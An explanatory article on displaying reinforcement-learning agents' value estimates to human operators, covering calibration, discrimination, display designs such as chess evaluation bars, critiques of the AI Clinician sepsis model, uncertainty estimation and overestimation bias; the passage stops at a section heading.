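# Showing an Agent's Own Value Estimates to Its Human Operators

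## What an agent's value estimate is and how it reaches the operator

A value estimate is an AI agent's learned prediction of how well things will go from its present situation, or after a particular action. Agents compute these estimates to compare possible actions and choose between them. Chess engines do this, as do many robots and some experimental systems that recommend drug doses in intensive care. Designers can also display the estimate to the operator, the person who can accept, change or reject what the agent recommends or does. Whether this helps the operator catch more bad recommendations is partly an empirical question.

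*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can't judge what a machine is able to do by watching it for a while, as they often can with another person, because machines succeed and fail in unhuman ways and usually don't report their own limits. The paper's running example is a self-driving doughnut truck that must reach its customer while a motorcycle gang roams the roads, ready to steal the cargo. Before each run, a dispatch supervisor who doesn't know the truck's software in detail must decide whether to let it go ahead. A forecast from the truck might help the supervisor decide.

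### The basic terms, in one example

Value estimates come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns which actions to take from the points it collects. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, defines the standard terms. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, perhaps its position on a map) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number its designers chose to mark good and bad results. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the total reward from a given moment on.

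*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) gave a simulated robot −1 point for every move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for driving into a crater, which ended the run. Suppose a robot with the same scoring has to carry a parcel across rough ground to a customer and can take one of two routes. The long route takes fifteen moves and has no craters, so its return is always 100 − 15 = 85. The short route takes five moves, but the robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling into a crater on the third. Its return is 95 nine times in ten and −103 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−103) = 75.2.

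These averages are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return from state s, averaged over the actions the policy might take there. If the robot picks each route half the time midway through training, V at the depot is 80.1. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, here +4.9 for the long route and −4.9 for the short one. Once the robot has learned always to take the long route, V rises to 85 and the advantage of that route falls to zero, although the route itself has not changed.

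Most agents also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Murphy gives the case of a single reward of 1.0 fifteen steps away, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86. Discounting keeps the sum finite on tasks that never end, and it favours agents that reach their goals quickly. The parcel figures above use γ = 1. At γ = 0.95 the long route is worth only 38.0 and the short one 59.9, so the robot would now recommend the short route, over exactly the same ground.

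The robot does not start with the one-in-ten figure and has to learn from experience. In the common actor–critic design, the actor chooses actions and the critic learns to predict returns. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that developers fit the critic by regression, adjusting it to minimize the squared gap between its predictions and a set of targets. A target can be the return that the agent actually collected. It can also be the reward for one step plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. For example, if the critic correctly estimates a value of 86 one move along the long route, the target for the depot is −1 + 86 = 85. The value estimate is the critic's output, which can differ from the true V or Q.

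### Four numbers that displays confuse

A screen that reads "value", "score" or "confidence" could be showing one of several things. The most direct is the predicted return, in reward points. Its scale is arbitrary because, as Israelsen and colleagues note, designers can rescale the rewards without changing what the agent does. If every reward in the parcel example were multiplied by ten, the robot would drive just as before, but the long route would score 850. An operator who does not know the scale therefore learns little from a single value such as 75.

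A success probability is the chance that the whole task will end in success. It equals the undiscounted value when success earns 1, failure earns 0, and either one ends the run. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) states this result formally and uses it to score a robot's plans. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a model that estimates this probability at every moment of a run, learned only from whether each past run succeeded. In the robot system of *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), the value is instead minus the number of steps left until success, with a large negative number for failure. Under that definition, the long route would have a value of about −15 even if the robot were certain to arrive.

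A confidence score is a system's stated probability that a particular answer or prediction is right. For example, the robot's camera software might label a dark patch as a crater with a confidence of 0.92. That score doesn't measure the robot's chance of completing the delivery, which can be poor even when the robot identifies every object in front of it with near certainty.

Uncertainty about a value estimate has two sources. One is chance in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty. The short route's value is 75.2, but any actual delivery returns either 95 or −103, and more data will not narrow that gap. Israelsen and colleagues criticize V in general for keeping the average outcome but leaving out the spread, the worst case and the odds of something extreme.

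| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return, no discounting | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Predicted return, γ = 0.95 | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| Success probability | 90% | 100% |
| Standard deviation of the undiscounted return | 59.4 | 0 |

The other source is lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). If the critic has only ten runs on the short route to learn from, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them ended in a crater. A critic fitted to ten such runs would value the route at 95, above the long one. More runs would correct the error.

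*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that reports uncertainty from lack of data separately from uncertainty due to chance. In effect, it keeps many plausible versions of the critic, each predicting a range of returns. Disagreement between the versions indicates a lack of data, while a wide range that they agree on indicates that the outcome depends on chance. The team first tested this in toy worlds. In one, the agent walked along a cliff edge while wind pushed it downwards 20% of the time, and the estimate of uncertainty due to chance was highest where the wind could do most harm. In another, which had no randomness, the researchers withheld almost all experience of the central square, and the estimate of uncertainty from lack of data rose there.

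They then applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, using 752 patient states and 25 possible combinations of drug and fluid doses. Their sketch of a bedside display shows a "confidence score", which comes from the lack-of-data estimate, next to a separate indication of how variable the patient's outcome is. The score is closer to a measure of how much data the agent had on similar cases, but a clinician could easily read it as the probability that the dose is right.

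### What the operator sees

The simplest way to show a value estimate is to state it in a sentence. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) gave some users the average Q-value of each of two paths in a small grid world, 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Other users saw the values as a heat map over the grid. The two numbers alone don't show whether a gap of 0.18 is large or what causes it, because a Q-value combines everything that might happen later into one number.

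A ranked list puts every option next to its value, so the parcel operator would see the long route at 85 and the short one at 75.2. An agent that already computes Q for each action can produce the list with almost no extra computation. A chess engine that searches ahead needs much more. The documentation of Stockfish, a leading engine, advises users to ask for only one line of play, because computing several takes effort away from finding the best move. More elaborate interfaces let the user explore. PolicyExplainer, introduced in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), displays the states, the policy and the expected future rewards, and lets the user ask why the agent took one action and not another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some of its panels give an overview, while others show the Q-values of a single state.

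Designers can also split the value by type of reward and draw a bar for each. The long route would show +100 for arriving and −15 for moves. The short route would show +90 for arriving, −4.8 for moves and −10 for craters. The bars still add up to 85 and 75.2, but the operator can now see that the short route saves about ten points in moves and loses twenty through the risk of a crash. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such a display in a simple strategy game, with six reward types such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Participants, none of whom had studied AI, were told that the bars were "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future".

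For tasks that take minutes, the display can show the value estimate as a curve over time. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) plots this curve for a tea-making robot during one successful run and one failed run. In the failed run, the curve fluctuates but stays low after the robot stops making progress. The two runs were hand-picked, so they can't establish how often the curve is right.

Some designs replace the number with words. Conlon and colleagues had their robot simulate each task 100 times before starting, compare the simulated returns with a threshold, and report one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", as in "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The calculation comes from Israelsen and colleagues. U is the average amount by which returns exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting runs above it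 as zero. The score is (U − L) / (U + L) and ranges from −1 to 1. With the threshold at 0, as in the experiment, the short parcel route scores 0.78 and the long one 1, and both get the label "very good". With the threshold at 80, the long route keeps its label but the short one drops to "fair", so the label depends on the threshold somebody chooses.

Probably the most familiar display of all is the evaluation bar beside an online chess board, which shifts towards white or black as one side gains the upper hand. Engines traditionally gave their evaluations in pawns. In current versions of Stockfish, an evaluation of +1.0 stands for a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0.0 for an almost certain draw. The chess site Lichess takes the same engine's score and converts it with a formula fitted to games between human players rated about 2300:

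Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Lichess converts a chess engine's evaluation from centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) into a percentage chance of winning, because raw centipawns mislead people. Its formula turns a one-pawn advantage, written +1.0, into 59%, though a conversion that describes different players can give a different percentage. By the Lichess formula, losing 300 centipawns from an even position cuts the winning chances from 50% to 25%, while the same loss from +10 to +7 lowers them by less than five percentage points.

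Even a percentage can be ambiguous. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that until July 2019 the engine Leela Chess Zero counted a draw as half a win, so its output was an expected score rather than a probability of winning. An output of 50% could mean a certain draw or a position in which either side might win. Newer versions give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In one sample output these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, for an expected score of 55.7%. In one drawn championship game, Stockfish's evaluation stayed at 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw was below 50% until move 50.

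### The argument for showing the number

The case for showing the operator a value estimate rests on five premises. If all of them hold, an operator who sees it should catch more bad recommendations than one who does not.

1. The number is accurate. When the display gives a 90% chance of success, about nine deliveries in ten succeed, and when it predicts a return of 75, returns average about 75. The term for this agreement is calibration.
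2. The number is lower when the recommendation is bad. If the robot proposes the short route on a morning when rain has opened new craters, the estimate falls below its level on a dry morning. Accuracy on average does not guarantee this. A robot that displays 90% before every run, and succeeds in nine runs out of ten, gives the operator no way to tell which run to stop.
3. The number measures what the operator wants. Points for arriving, for moves and for craters have to cover what matters about a delivery, or come close. If the parcel must also arrive dry, the reward has to reflect that.
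4. The operator uses the number well. A low estimate leads to a check, a change of route or a refusal in the cases that call for one, and a high estimate does not talk the operator out of a justified objection.
5. The number stays informative once people act on it. Operators will stop runs that score low, and developers will adjust agents whose runs keep getting stopped. After those changes, a low number still has to mark a bad recommendation.

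## When a value estimate is accurate: calibration, ranking and checking against outcomes

The first premise requires calibration and the second requires discrimination, and a number can have either without the other. Discrimination means that the number is lower for bad recommendations than for good ones, whatever its absolute level. An operator who wants to catch bad recommendations needs discrimination first, as a small calculation shows.

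### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Predictions are calibrated when the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) write this as f(X) = E[Y | f(X)], where f(X) is the prediction and Y is the outcome. The same condition applies to success probabilities and predicted returns.

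Three measures are in common use. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the fraction of its recommendations that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |fraction right in bin b − average probability shown in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each stated probability p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a good recommendation and 0 for a bad one:

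Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(good scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for reward points as well as percentages.

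Two hypothetical systems each make 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good. One always shows 80%, while the other shows 99% on every good recommendation and 95% on every bad one.

| | Always shows 80% | Shows 99% if good, 95% if bad |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bad recommendations found by checking the 20 lowest scores | 4, on average | 20 |

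The constant display is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. It still has the better Brier score because that score adds miscalibration to refinement error, which is the variation in outcomes among cases given the same score. The constant display's 0.160 is all refinement error, and the other display's 0.181 is all miscalibration. Somebody who has compared past scores with outcomes can correct the miscalibration by relabelling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%, which lowers that display's Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't help the constant display, because it gives good and bad cases the same number.

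Calibration still matters to the operator, because someone who has never seen the second system's record would probably take 95% as approval. It also helps the operator decide whether to check a recommendation. If checking subtracts one point and catching a bad recommendation adds ten, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad recommendation exceeds 10%, and the operator needs a calibrated number to know when that is.

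A high AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms either. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict death from intensive-care records, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85. At one reasonable threshold, it flagged 73.1% of the data points from patients who later died and 20% of those from survivors. Only 33.8% of the flags were correct, because few of the data points (about 12%, as these figures imply) came from patients who died.

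### Why returns are harder to check than answers

A tester can check a confidence score on a factual question by comparing the answer with the answer key. Returns are noisier, and a crash lowers the parcel robot's return so much that the tester would need about 565 deliveries to estimate the short route's average return to within about five points.

The estimate is also conditional on a policy, since Q assumes that the agent will make every later decision too. If a dispatcher takes over the robot after its third move, the result no longer tests the estimate. This assumption also affects how much the values differ between actions. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) found that its sepsis agent gave nearly equal values to all treatments when a patient was fairly healthy. The paper explains that the values assume the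 best possible choice at every later step, so the agent could undo a poor choice an hour later. In critical patients the values spread out, because some mistakes were irreversible.

Outcomes often come late. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes sepsis records that each hold up to 20 treatment decisions and a single outcome, survival or death. That outcome cannot show which decision was at fault. Nobody sees the outcome of an action that wasn't taken, either, so if the dispatcher sends the robot by the long route, the short route's estimate for that morning goes untested.

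Van der Laan and Kallus deal with the delay by checking the critic one step at a time. They call a value function v Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)]

where S is the current state, R is the next reward and S′ is the next state, with the agent following the policy under evaluation. In practice, a tester gathers all the states that the critic values at about 75, looks one step ahead in each, and adds the reward received to the discounted value of the state that follows. These sums should average 75. The tester does not have to wait for the end of the run.

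The true value function always passes this check, but so do some bad ones, because errors can cancel out among states with the same predicted value. A critic that gives every state the same number passes if that number equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. It is the counterpart of the display that always shows 80%. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that separates the two problems:

error of v ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error)

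Refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the critic's output. C measures how much the states the agent later visits differ from those in the data, and is at least 1. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is therefore at least 100, so the error in the value could be large even when the calibration error is small.

Their repair relabels the critic's output without changing the critic itself. It groups states by predicted value, replaces each group's value with the average of its one-step sums, and repeats until the values settle. In simulated problems where the researchers had cut the critic's training short, this reduced the squared error of the values by about 20%. They also tried it on Hopper, a standard simulated one-legged robot, with a better-trained critic and eleven policies. Calibration error fell by a little over a fifth, but the critic's squared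 one-step prediction error hardly changed (1.002 times the original). Relabelling corrected the scale of the values without adding any information about which actions were good.

### How the AI Clinician computes its values

The best-known attempt to learn treatment values from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients who have it.

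The team took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one Boston hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results described the patient. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the agent's states. Each treatment combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible treatments. The agent received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The discount factor was 0.99.

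The researchers used 80% of the records to count how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then computed the Q-values and the policy that takes the highest-valued treatment in every state. Without discounting, a treatment after which 90% of patients eventually survive has a Q-value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.

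No patient had been treated under this policy, so the team had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. The method they chose, weighted importance sampling, counts a patient's outcome more heavily the more closely the doctors' treatment resembled what the AI would have done:

1. For each decision in a patient's record, divide the probability that the AI policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors choose it in that state.
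2. Multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight.
3. Multiply each patient's return by the weight and add up the results.
4. Divide by the sum of the weights.

If the AI policy always picks a single treatment, one disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues therefore had the policy pick its preferred treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time.

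As a toy case, suppose there are only two possible doses, doctors choose each half the time, and every patient needs two decisions. A matching dose has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and a non-matching dose has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.

| Patient | Doses that match the AI policy | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 3.9204 | +100 |
| B | First only | 0.0396 | −100 |
| C | Second only | 0.0396 | +100 |
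| D | Neither | 0.0004 | −100 |

Two of the four patients survived, so the doctors' average return is 0. The estimate for the AI policy is 392 / 4 = 98. Patient A carries 98% of the weight, so if A had died, the estimate would have been −98. Longer stays make the problem worse, because with fourteen decisions only one patient in 16,384 would match the AI policy throughout.

The researchers built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where they estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI's at 84.5. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the system to study how clinicians respond to its advice (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). They used 18,143 patients from a newer release of the Boston data, and their version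 had an estimated policy value of 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

That figure is an average for the whole policy. It can't tell a doctor which of today's recommendations is bad, and it isn't a survival rate. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate conversion, in which m is the death rate and T is the average number of steps in a stay:

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m)

With γ = 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%. The actual hospital death rate in that database was 16.4%, so the conversion works well there. The AI's 84.5 corresponds to about 1.4%, and the replication's 83.8 to about 1.8%. If these estimates were right, better dosing of two treatments would prevent around nine in ten deaths. Komorowski and colleagues themselves point out that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. An overestimate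 is a much more likely explanation than an improvement of that size.

### Criticism of the estimates

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's authors, had tested this kind of evaluation on a very similar model with 750 states and 25 treatments. They did not soften their policy, and an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had treatment that matched it throughout and so counted towards the estimate. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

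The same method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who match that policy are those who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. An estimator that ranks no treatment for sepsis highest can't be trusted to identify a good policy.

Estimates that rely on a learned model of patients avoid the matching problem, but Gottesman and colleagues found them too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95, the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a value of 50 implied that nobody would die, yet some of the model's estimates reached 70. The recommendations were also unstable. When the team repeated the learning with 100 states and different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

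As another kind of evidence, the 2018 paper on the AI Clinician reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's suggestions. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the suggested doses are small. Patients whose doses are close to a small suggestion are therefore mostly less sick, whether or not the policy is good.

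In 2019, Russell Jeter and three co-authors published a critique of the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They accepted that the method evaluates the no-treatment policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explains the AI's high estimated value, since the AI recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a fair point about what the policy recommends, but it doesn't address how few patients determine the estimate. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. At a rate of 5% per decision, only one patient in 8,000 would receive the AI's preferred treatment three times in a row.

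To show that their model of patients was sound, the researchers simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This is impressive calibration, but it tests the model only on the treatment patients actually had, not on what would happen under the AI's policy. The researchers stressed that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

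The 2018 paper also includes a plot meant to confirm calibration. It sorts the returns of the doctors' treatments into 100 bins and shows that patients in the higher bins died less often. Liu and colleagues found the same relationship with their own model. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* uses such bins to convert an AI policy's predicted return into a death rate. This assumes that the relationship seen under the doctors' policy also holds under the AI's.

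A falling curve of this kind is evidence of discrimination, mostly between patients. Suppose a critic assigns mildly ill patients a value of about 90 and severely ill patients about 20, whatever the dose. Its values would separate survivors from non-survivors well, and the plot would look excellent, but they wouldn't help a doctor decide whether a particular dose is wrong for a particular patient. For that, the values have to rank treatments correctly for the same patient.

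Hospital records may not contain enough information to compare the values of treatments reliably. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how severe the illness would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later. Models that received the doses given in the meantime had almost the same errors as models that did not. Replacing the true doses with zeros, or with doses shuffled between patients, also made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have failed to use the dose information well. But if the effect of a dose is so hard to detect in the records, much of the difference between two treatments' Q-values could be noise. They also cite a suggestion from Jeter's critique that, in severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low values because so many of these patients die, while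 a rare treatment can have a high value based on a few patients who happened to survive.

Missing information can also bias the value estimates. Doctors notice things at the bedside that never enter the record, and these affect both the treatment they choose and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most such outputs should be treated as hypotheses to test, not as prescriptions. It calls for prospective studies, which follow new patients, before these systems guide treatment.

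### Attaching uncertainty to each treatment's value

The display can show some of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used a technique called bootstrapping, drawing 100 random samples of patients from their data, with replacement, and learning a new set of values from each. If a treatment's value changes a lot from one sample to the next, it is based on too few patients or on patients with very different outcomes. Refitting took little computation because the model had only 6,000 values, one for each combination of 200 states and 30 treatments.

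Their display then sorts the treatments into three groups. It marks a treatment as rejected if its value is significantly below that of the recommended one, marks the rest as accepted, and separately marks those that never occur in the data for that state. A doctor therefore sees a range of acceptable doses instead of a single instruction. Of the doctors' actual choices, 69.9% fell in the rejected group.

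That percentage probably overstates the evidence against the doctors. The statistical test compares 100 refitted values for one treatment with 100 for another, so running more refits makes the test more likely to reject a treatment without adding any patients. With 100 refits, the test can reject a treatment that still beats the other in nearly a third of the comparisons. Displaying the share of refits in which one treatment beats another would be more informative.

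The method of Festor and colleagues, which separates lack of data from chance, can be written in two lines once the returns that each version of the critic predicts are divided into quantiles (the low, middle and high outcomes, for example):

variance from lack of data = average over quantiles of (variance between versions)

variance from chance = variance over quantiles of (average between versions)

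Suppose one version of a model predicts that a treatment will return 60 or 100 with equal probability, and another predicts 40 or 80. The versions differ by 20 points on both the low and the high outcome, which gives a standard deviation of 10 from lack of data. Averaging the versions gives outcomes of 50 and 90, with a standard deviation of 20 from chance. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians give the recommendation little weight when lack of data dominates. When chance dominates, they suggest that the recommendation may be sound but the patient needs close watching. In their sepsis model, uncertainty from lack of data was correctly high only in states that the agent seldom visited.

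Nanayakkara and colleagues also combine predictions of the full range of returns for each treatment with bootstrapped copies of the model. Among patients who later died, the predicted returns had two peaks, one for survival and one for death, as early as 48 hours before death. The average of such a distribution can be a value that almost no patient would experience. The model was also least certain when patients began to deteriorate, which is when a doctor would most want a reliable estimate, because such states were uncommon in the data.

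None of these methods can detect an error shared by all the records. Liu and colleagues note that if the data are biased, every bootstrap resample has the same bias. For example, if doctors regularly withhold a drug from patients who look frail, and frailty isn't recorded, all 100 refits will attribute too many deaths to the lack of the drug. The refits will give similar values, so the display will show a narrow range around the wrong value.

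## Why the recommended action's estimate tends to be too high

The agent recommends the action with the highest estimated value, and the operator usually sees only that estimate. This makes the displayed number too high on average, even if the estimates for all the actions are right on average. Researchers call this overestimation bias. It weakens the first premise of the case for showing the number. It also weakens the second, because the overestimate is largest when the agent recommends the wrong action.

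### Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that an agent's estimate for each action contains a random error that averages zero. Whatever the errors happen to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the action that is truly best. Averaging over the errors gives

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)]

where Q̂(a) is the estimate for action a and E is the average over possible errors. The left side is the average number on the display. The right side is the true value of the best action, and the recommended action can't be worth more than that. The two sides are equal only if the best action always gets the highest estimate.

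The AI Clinician chooses among 25 treatments. Suppose all 25 are equally good for some patient, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival. The highest of 25 such errors averages 1.97 standard deviations, so the top estimate is on average about 9.8 points too high, which overstates the patient's chance of survival by about five percentage points.

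| Equally good actions | Bias if the error SD is 1 | Error SD 5 | Error SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 |

The bias is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of actions. It doesn't depend on the errors being normal or independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that when all actions are equally good and their errors add up to zero, the top estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)), where m is the number of actions and C is the average squared error. With 25 actions and C = 25, that minimum is about one point.

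Real actions usually differ in value, which reduces the bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the bias is largest when all the actions are equally good and disappears when one is so much better that errors can't make another look best. They expected more bias in navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, than in games with only a few good moves. The sepsis agent of Nanayakkara and colleagues gave nearly equal values to all treatments when patients were fairly healthy, so its top estimates for those patients are especially prone to this bias.

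The parcel robot's long route is worth 85 and its short route 75.2. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, the robot wrongly recommends the short route about 8% of the time. This happens only when the errors favour the short route by more than 9.8 points, so the estimate displayed with these wrong recommendations averages 81.7. When the robot correctly recommends the long route, the displayed estimate averages 85.6. The average displayed estimates therefore differ by only 3.9 points, although the routes' true values differ by 9.8.

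### The optimizer's curse and its correction

The same thing happens to anyone who ranks investments or projects by estimated value and picks the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that decision makers should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

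They also calculated how the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart, but a simulation error made it fall much too fast. Their 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, when each option is one standard deviation better than the next. With that gap, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the gap is two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. An agent that usually chooses well can therefore still show estimates that are too high.

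Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states how good such options usually are (the prior) and then pulls each estimate towards that level. If true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − μ)

Suppose the true values of 25 doses vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 5. The highest raw estimate averages 73.9, but that dose's true value averages only 66.9. The formula moves each estimate halfway to 60, which brings the highest to 66.9 on average.

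Shrinkage can also change the recommendation if some estimates are noisier than others. A rare dose might have an estimate of 80 with an error of 10, because only a few patients received it, while a common dose has an estimate of 75 with an error of 2. With the same prior, the rare dose drops to 64 and the common one to 72.9.

The correction depends on an accurate prior. An analyst who believes that true values vary by 10 points when they vary by 5 would display 71.1 for the top dose in the example, which is still 4.2 too high. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing between charitable projects, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a shrinkage method in simulations and on real data at Meta,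 and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. Both can be right, because a company that makes thousands of similar choices can learn from past results how much true values vary, whereas a clinician with an unusual patient has little to base a prior on. Shrinkage, like bootstrap resampling, does not remove errors shared by all the records.

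### How bootstrapped learning spreads the error

A one-off choice inflates one number. Agents that learn by bootstrapping make such a choice inside every update. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used algorithms, moves Q̂(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state, s′. The target is too high because of the maximum, and the inflated value then feeds into the targets for earlier states.

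If a hospital stay has 14 steps with 25 equally good doses at each, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of only half a point, taking the maximum at one step adds about one point to the estimate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the maxima at the 13 later steps add about 12 points to the estimated value of the first dose.

Thrun and Schwartz found much larger overestimates in a simulated robot that learned to reach a goal past an obstacle. The largest possible reward was 1, but with one of the less successful kinds of learned critic, the values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. They calculated that if the robot has five actions and needs 60 steps to reach the goal, errors of more than about 0.009 in the critic's output can stop the robot from learning the best route.

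*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette as an example. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the right choice is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of learning rates reduced this to about $9.60. An operator shown these values would see a large profit and might take the close agreement between the bets as a sign of reliability. The values converge to the true ones with unlimited experience, but 100,000 rounds were far too few.

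Large neural networks have the same problem. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver examined DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. They compared its predictions with the discounted returns its best policy collected and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so fast that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose. Overestimation would not change the agent's choices if every value were too high by the same amount, but in practice the errors differ between states, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting mistakes about which states are better.

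### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

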